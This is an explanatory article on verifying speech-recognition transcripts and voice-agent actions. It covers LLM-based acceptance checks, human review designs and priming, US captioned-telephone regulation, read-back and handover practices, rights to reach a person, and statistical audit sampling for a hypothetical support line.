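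*Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (Lathouwers et al., 2026) tests a rule for conversational speech. It accepts a transcript if two versions of Whisper produce identical text and GPT-5 finds nothing odd in it. The rule accepted 40.5% of the Dutch children's utterances, and 2.6% of the accepted transcripts contained an error. In English it accepted 21.0%, with errors in 2.0% of those. When GPT-5 was the only check on the better Dutch recogniser's transcripts, 11.1% of the accepted ones had an error, presumably because a wrong sentence can look normal.

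Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues (2025), in *Auto Review*, applied the idea to single values from phone calls. In 2024 their company's automated system rang insurers about patients' cover, and it got 9.8% of the patients' group numbers wrong. No database could correct them, since the call was the only source. Software reviewed each transcript afterwards and either approved the number or passed it to a person. In one version, a specially trained GPT-3.5 judged whether the number was right. In another, Gemini 1.5 extracted the number again, and the software approved it only if the two matched. The published rates imply these results for 1,000 group numbers:

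| | Approved unseen | Wrong among those | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 98 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 judges the number | 938 | 42 | 62 |
| Gemini 1.5 extracts it again | 318 | 2 | 682 |

GPT-3.5 saved far more work but approved more than 40% of the wrong numbers. Both models are now old, and newer ones may allow a better compromise. For a number that decides whether a patient gets treatment, the stricter version may still be worth the extra staff time.

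## Human review, transfer to a person and audits

When software passes a doubtful value to a person, the person's accuracy depends partly on whether they have read the machine's version. An organisation can have someone edit the machine's draft, transcribe the audio before seeing the draft, check only the passages that the software flags, or repeat the speech clearly to speech recognition software.

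### Four ways to involve a person

| Design | What the person works from | Time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the draft | Audio and machine text together | Less than typing from scratch, unless the draft is very poor | Mostly plausible errors that the editor accepts |
| Transcribe first, then compare | Audio alone, then a list of differences | Four to ten times the length of the audio, plus the comparison | Words that person and machine both got wrong in the same way |
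| Check flagged passages | Flagged words and the audio around them | Depends on the number of flags | Every error without a flag, including missing words |
| Repeat the speech | Live audio | The length of the call | The person's slips and the recogniser's |

Editing a draft, also called post-editing, is the most common design because it usually saves time. *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, an older experiment with online workers, found that editing saved time only when the draft's word error rate (WER) was below about 30%. Above 45%, the workers got faster again because many cleared the draft and typed their own text. At error rates above 50%, 42.5% of workers did this, compared with 7.1% at rates below 30%. Current recognisers stay well under 30% on most speech. Exceptions include severe dysarthria, where a draft would probably slow the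 editor down.

Someone who transcribes a recording before seeing the recogniser's draft can't copy its mistakes. Software then lists the differences between the two versions, and the person listens to those places again. In the religious radio study, one person got an estimated 1.3% of words wrong and the recogniser 3.9%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.05% of words (0.013 × 0.039). The true share is higher because some words are hard for everyone, but most of the person's errors would still appear on the list.

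Checking only flagged words may save little time if many of those words are correct. In the mild-noise test of Whisper's confidence scores described earlier, a threshold would flag about 275 words in a 1,000-word transcript to catch 38 of its 50 errors. At five seconds per flagged word, checking would take 23 minutes and leave at least 12 errors. A thousand words take six or seven minutes to say, so a fast transcriber could type them from scratch in about 27 minutes.

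In the last design, often called respeaking or revoicing, a person in a quiet room listens to the call and repeats it to a recogniser, so the software doesn't have to process the caller's accent, a bad line or a television in the background. According to the Federal Register (2018), assistants who caption US phone calls train the software on their own voices and have limited opportunity to correct its output. Respeaking takes one person's full attention for the whole call.

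### Clinical notes in 2016

The best count of what editing achieves is now dated. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two US health organisations had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers counted errors at every stage and classed an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

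| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. One in 13 signed notes still contained a clinically significant error. In one case, a doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The speech recogniser omitted "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it. The instruction in the signed note was to take the drug every four hours, which looks normal to a reader.

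The edited note came back after a median of about an hour, and doctors signed it a median of 23 hours later. Those figures include waiting, so they don't measure the work involved, but they mean many doctors were checking a note about a patient they had seen the day before.

The final error rate may be an underestimate. A student made each reference transcript by replaying the audio at different speeds while looking at the transcriptionist's version, so any plausible mistake the student accepted from that version was counted as correct. The researchers checked patients' records where the audio was unclear, which would have caught some of these mistakes, particularly wrong drug names.

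Many clinics now have no transcriptionist, so only the doctor checks the software's draft. If the doctors in 2016 had received all 468 serious errors and caught half, as they did with the 41 they received, 234 would have remained. They might have caught more, because raw drafts contained more obvious nonsense. Today's drafts also start with fewer recognition errors. Ontario's test of AI scribes counted mistakes only in the drafts, so it doesn't show how many get past a doctor in 2026.

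### Priming and over-reliance

Reading a transcript changes what a listener hears. Suppose a transcript says "please do now cancel my order", but line noise covers the end of the third word in the recording. The sound fits both "now" and "not", and an editor who has read the transcript is likely to hear "now". Psychologists call this priming. Harrington and colleagues cite experiments on forensic recordings in which listeners' perception changed after they read an existing transcript or merely learned the circumstances of the recording.

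The same paper reports a 2026 pilot by Harrington and Tompkinson, in which people checked machine transcripts against recordings with good sound. Fewer than half of the reviewers corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. If two reviewers each caught half of such errors independently, together they would catch 75%, but they would catch fewer in practice because the same wrong word in the draft can prime them both.

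Police transcribers face many errors of this kind. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, a linguistic study of recogniser errors, found that 32.4% of substitutions changed the meaning but made sense in context. Of those, 63.4% also sounded like the original, or about a fifth of all substitutions. The researchers expect these to be the hardest for a reviewer to spot. They didn't test that, though the pilot results suggest the same.

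Reviewers can also over-rely on the machine and stop listening carefully because it is usually right. Harrington and colleagues cite a 2026 warning that people who regard drafts as "good enough" will review them less and less carefully. This could cancel out the benefit of a better recogniser. For example, a reviewer who catches nine of the ten errors in a poor draft would leave one. If the reviewer then grew complacent and caught only 60% of the three errors in a better draft, 1.2 would remain on average.

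A supervisor can measure reviewers' complacency by planting errors in the drafts they check. Suppose she plants 50 realistic errors in copies of some drafts and the reviewers correct 35, or 70%. If they also correct 14 real errors in those drafts, the drafts probably contained about 20 real errors, of which about six remain. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as plausible as the real ones, and someone has to remove the planted errors the reviewers missed.

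A simpler remedy for the few words that matter most is to hide the draft from the reviewer. To check an account number, for example, the reviewer listens only to the seconds of audio in which the caller gives it, types what she hears, and then sees the stored number. This applies the transcribe-first design to one field and takes well under a minute.

### Captions for phone calls in the United States

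US captioned telephone service has used human-assisted and fully automatic transcription on real calls for years. A person with hearing loss listens to the other party while reading captions of their speech. The service is free to users, and telecoms companies pay into a fund that pays providers for each captioned minute.

Originally, an assistant usually revoiced the call. In June 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, ruled that providers could caption calls with a speech recogniser alone, a recogniser with an assistant, or a stenographer. According to the Federal Register, the FCC reasoned that automatic captions are faster, cheaper and more private, and keep working when a storm closes a call centre. It also judged that their accuracy had improved enough.

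Speech Technology's *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition* reports that this judgement relied on tests by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The coalition objected that MITRE used a small sample, tested in ideal laboratory conditions, and used different methods for different technologies. The last objection is the most serious, because a difference in method can be mistaken for a difference in accuracy.

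Some providers first used automation as a backup. According to the FCC's *CaptionCall Certified to Provide IP CTS Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), one company planned to use it only when no assistant was free. Automation soon became the normal service. The FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) puts the fully automatic share of minutes at about 15% in mid-2021, 43.5% in 2022 and 74.6% in 2023. By December 2023 it had reached 85%.

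That growth isn't good evidence that users found automatic captions more accurate, because the fund paid providers $1.30 a minute for either kind. In 2023 an automatic minute cost providers about $0.60 and an assisted one $1.04, so they kept about 70 cents from each automatic minute and 26 cents from each assisted one. Users who had a choice increasingly chose automatic captions, but providers that offered a choice had a substantially higher share of assisted minutes than those that decided for their users.

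The FCC has since set separate rates for automatic and assisted captioning. According to its *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), the fund pays $0.95 a minute for automatic captioning and $1.45 for assisted captioning in the year to June 2027, plus $0.23 a minute if the assistant earns at least $18.38 an hour. Without that supplement, assisted captioning costs the fund $30 more per hour of conversation.

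The FCC order allows the higher rate only when an assistant is dedicated to one call and is actively revoicing, typing or correcting. Someone who watches several calls at once, or watches without correcting, doesn't count. This standard is also useful for any company that advertises a "human in the loop", because a supervisor watching twenty calls can't correct many words on any of them.

Speed is automation's clearest advantage. The FCC's *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021) proposed defining caption delay as the time from when a word can be heard to when it appears on the user's screen. In tests, fully automatic services averaged delays of one or two seconds. A human assistant has to hear the words before repeating them, which unavoidably adds some delay. The FCC asked whether to time a word's first appearance, which would reward providers for rushing out wrong words, or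 its corrected version, which would penalise them for fixing mistakes.

Nobody has set an accuracy standard to go with these rates. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024) reports the conclusions of a working group of providers, researchers and user advocates. Phone captions had existed in the US since 2004 without a defined standard for accuracy or delay. The group agreed unanimously that future thresholds should apply equally to people and software, though the two make different types of errors. It recommended one public test procedure for both, using WER until there is a measure that matches users' judgements more closely and gives repeatable scores.

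The FCC let automation take over most of the service without a common test of whether it was as accurate as human assistants. In 2024 it acknowledged that it lacked definitive measurements of quality and that assistants may improve accuracy on a substantial portion of calls.

New providers start with conditional approval, which lets the regulator assess them in operation and can last for years. The FCC's *Extension of Conditional Certification of Global Caption, Inc* (2026) extends a prison caption provider's approval, first granted in January 2024, to June 2027. In *Internet-Based Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization* (2026), the FCC also asks for comments on using speech recognisers in relay calls, where a deaf person types and reads, and on whether those calls need quality measures.

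### Reading back and spelling out

A voice agent can ask the caller to check a value before acting on it, but callers often miss errors when listening. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) cites a 2018 experiment by Hong and Findlater in which people missed about half of recognition errors when a synthetic voice read the text at 200 words a minute. Short or similar-sounding words are hard to tell apart by ear, especially in noise, and people who rarely hear a mistake stop expecting one. If an agent mishears 8% of account numbers and callers catch half of those errors, 4% of account numbers would still be wrong.

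A slow read-back in small groups should do better. "One five" is safer than "fifteen", which sounds like "fifty". The agent should also read the value from the command it is about to send. If the language model composes the read-back from its memory of the conversation, it can say the right number and send the wrong one. A safe order for a payment is:

1. The caller gives the amount, and the software enters it in a draft command.
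2. The agent reads the amount in that command aloud, digit by digit.
3. If the caller agrees, the software sends the command.
4. The billing system returns a result, and the software sends the customer a text message based on it.

Callers are often satisfied when they should not be, as the simulated billing calls showed. The text message is important because it gives them something to read and, if necessary, dispute.

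Reading back a name can't reveal that the agent has typed "Smith" for "Smyth", because the two sound the same. The agent has to ask for the spelling, although agents in the τ-Voice tests also misheard names that callers spelled out. Street names need similar care. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026), 15 models from four companies got US street names wrong 44% of the time on average when people from across the country's linguistic groups spoke them. After one failed attempt, the phone's keypad works better than speech for digits, as does a link to a web form for an address.

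### Handing over a live call

An agent should transfer a call when the expected loss from its mistakes exceeds the cost of a person's time. Let p be the extra chance that the agent gets the request wrong compared with a person, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of the transfer. Then the rule is to transfer when

p × L > C

If a transfer costs $8 and correcting a wrong payment costs $400, the agent should transfer the call once the probability of a mistake, p, exceeds 2%. For a question about opening hours, where a mistake might cost $5, a transfer is never worthwhile on this measure because it costs more than the mistake.

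A company rarely knows p during a call, so it needs signs that p has risen. One sign is a second failed identity check, because a caller who has failed twice will probably fail again, as the earlier example of bad phone lines showed. Other signs are a request the caller has had to repeat, voices in the background, an error from the billing system, or a correction from the caller after a read-back. Fraud, bereavement and threats to cut off supply justify an immediate transfer because L is large. So does a plain request for a person, since a caller who can tell that the agent has misunderstood has better evidence about p than the software has.

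When the FCC opened phone captioning to automation in 2018, it told applicants who planned to combine software and human assistants to describe how they would decide when to switch between them. TLPC's *IP CTS Reply Comment* (2024), from a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argues that users must be able to switch to an assistant during a call. Choosing a different provider doesn't help someone whose captions fail while a doctor is giving test results.

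The AI agent should pass on the information it has collected so the caller doesn't have to start again. But a summary can prime the employee, just as a draft can prime an editor. If it reads "customer wants to cancel", the employee may hear the next unclear sentence as a request to cancel. A better handover separates what the caller has confirmed, what the agent heard but did not confirm, which changes have been made in the billing system, and which security checks the caller has passed. The employee can then begin with "I understand you're calling about an order. What would you like us to do with it?" and check the summary against the answer.

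### Laws on access to a person

Some laws now give customers a right to a human, but their coverage is uneven. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain human intervention in some fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The article wouldn't cover most calls about a bill. EU Directive 2023/2673, which applies from June 2026, covers financial contracts made at a distance. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, the consumer can ask for a person before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. It is less clear whether a voice agent on an ordinary phone line counts as an "online tool".

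Spain's Law 10/2025, a customer service law passed in December 2025, bars large companies and suppliers of basic services from relying on automated answering alone and gave them a year to adapt. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI and, on request, transfer customers to a person in the United States. The clinic's petition would require every automatic phone captioning provider to offer an assistant. The FCC mentioned the petition in its 2024 order but did not rule on it.

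A right to speak to a person is of little use if the caller has to wait 45 minutes, as the fraud victim at Action Fraud did. The FCC's caption rules require providers to answer 85% of calls within ten seconds. A customer service law needs a similar limit on the time between asking for a person and speaking to one.

### How many calls to audit

An audit estimates how often serious errors get through all these checks. Suppose auditors examine 300 randomly chosen calls and find none. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible with 95% confidence:

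p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

When auditors find no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of calls they checked gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the serious error rate. To get that limit down to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 calls without a serious error. If they find one serious error in 300 calls, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they find two, to about 2.1%.

On a line that receives 50,000 calls a day, as Commonwealth Bank's does, a 1% limit would still be consistent with up to 500 serious errors daily. The limit also holds only if auditors notice every serious error. If they catch only 70%, it rises to about 1.4% (1.0 / 0.7).

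Two auditors who work separately can estimate how many errors both have missed. In the clinical study, two people marked a sample of 33 notes and found 329 errors of all kinds between them, but only 171 of those were found by both. If each found about 250 and they missed errors independently, the likely total is

250 × 250 / 171 ≈ 365

so about 36 errors escaped both. The real number was probably higher, since a plausible error tends to escape everyone. Most of the errors that only one person marked were trivial. On whether an error was clinically significant, two doctors agreed 85.7% of the time. A company should therefore write down what counts as serious before it starts, with examples, and have a second person judge the doubtful cases.

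An average can also hide a group of callers whom the system serves badly. If one caller in ten has a particular accent, a random sample of 300 calls contains about 30 from that group. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 30 calls, the group's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5%. To learn as much about that group as about callers overall, the company needs 300 calls from the group. It must then weight each group by its share of all calls when calculating the overall error rate. The following figures are invented.

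| Group of calls | Share of all calls | Audited | Serious errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | 80% | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Poor line | 15% | 300 | 6 | 2.0% |
| Caller failed the first identity check | 5% | 300 | 15 | 5.0% |

The groups must not overlap, so a caller who failed the first check belongs only in the last row. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.33% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.8%. Dividing all 22 errors by all 900 calls would give 2.4%, about three times the correct figure, because the audit deliberately included a disproportionate number of difficult calls.

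The FCC Disability Advisory Committee's *Methods for Assessing the Quality of IP Captioned Telephone Service (IPCTS)* (2017) is a good guide to which groups to include. It recommends varying the type of call, from social to medical, and the speaker's accent, age, sex and speed. It also suggests recording details of background noise, such as a television or traffic, and of the connection, from good Wi-Fi to weak mobile signal. Calls are worth grouping by connection because a recogniser can't transcribe sound that is lost in transmission. Bochner, Indelicato and Konnur (2023), in *Effects of Sound Quality on the Accuracy of Telephone Captions*, examined automatic captions of degraded phone audio, including audio with packet loss, where parts of the sound never arrive. Phone systems usually log packet loss, so a company can sort calls by it without listening to them.

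Accents are harder to audit, because no log records them and software that guesses them adds its own mistakes. A company can ask a sample of customers to describe how they speak, or pay people with known accents to make test calls. The FCC proposed in 2021 that those who handle test calls shouldn't be able to recognise them, and that providers shouldn't be relied on to measure their own accuracy. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) use people with aphasia as a case study and call for audits that involve the affected community. People with aphasia may notice failures that other auditors wouldn't think to look for, such as an agent that treats every long pause as the end of a sentence.

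The audit sample has to come from all calls, including those where the caller hung up, and the company must draw it before deleting the audio. The auditor listens first, writes down what the caller wanted and each critical field, and only then opens the transcript and the account. Reading the transcript first would expose her to the priming that the audit should detect.

### A design for one support line

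A hypothetical electricity company receives 10,000 calls a week. Its voice agent handles routine calls, and staff take those where a mistake would be expensive or a rule is hard to apply.

| Type of call | Handled by | Check before anything changes |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, due date, power cuts | Agent | Identity check for account details, by keypad after one failure |
| Bill payment, meter reading | Agent | Slow read-back of the figure in the command |
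| New address, email or bank details | Agent collects, a person approves | Caller spells it out; the reviewer listens before seeing the entry |
| Payment plans, disputes, disconnection, bereavement, fraud | Staff | Employee reads back the agreed change |

Every caller can reach a person by asking once, and the agent transfers anyone who fails the identity check twice. After each change, the billing system sends a text message with the details now on file. If contact or bank details change, it also sends a notice to the old address or number, so that an impostor can't change them unnoticed.

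If customers change their details 500 times a week and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take about 17 hours a week. The company also audits 300 calls handled by the AI agent and 300 handled by staff each month, which takes 150 hours a month at 15 minutes a call. Together, the reviews and audits need about one and a half full-time employees.

To make the comparison with staff fair, the company sends a random 5% of callers with balance or payment queries straight to a person, and draws the 300 staff calls from those. It compares them with the AI agent's calls of the same types, including calls the agent transferred. One month of calls is too few to show which is better. If the true rates of serious error are 1% and 2%, the company needs about 2,300 calls from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which takes eight months.

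Each month it also records how many customers ring again within a week about the same problem, how long callers wait after asking for a person, who fails the identity check and on what kind of line, and how many planted errors the reviewers catch. It doesn't set a target for the containment rate, the share of calls completed without a transfer to a person, because staff could meet a target by making it harder to reach a person.

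If auditors find three or more serious errors in the month's 300 agent calls, the company hands the affected type of call back to staff until it has found the cause. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 6% of months if the true error rate were 0.3%, and would trigger in about 94% of months if the rate were 2%.
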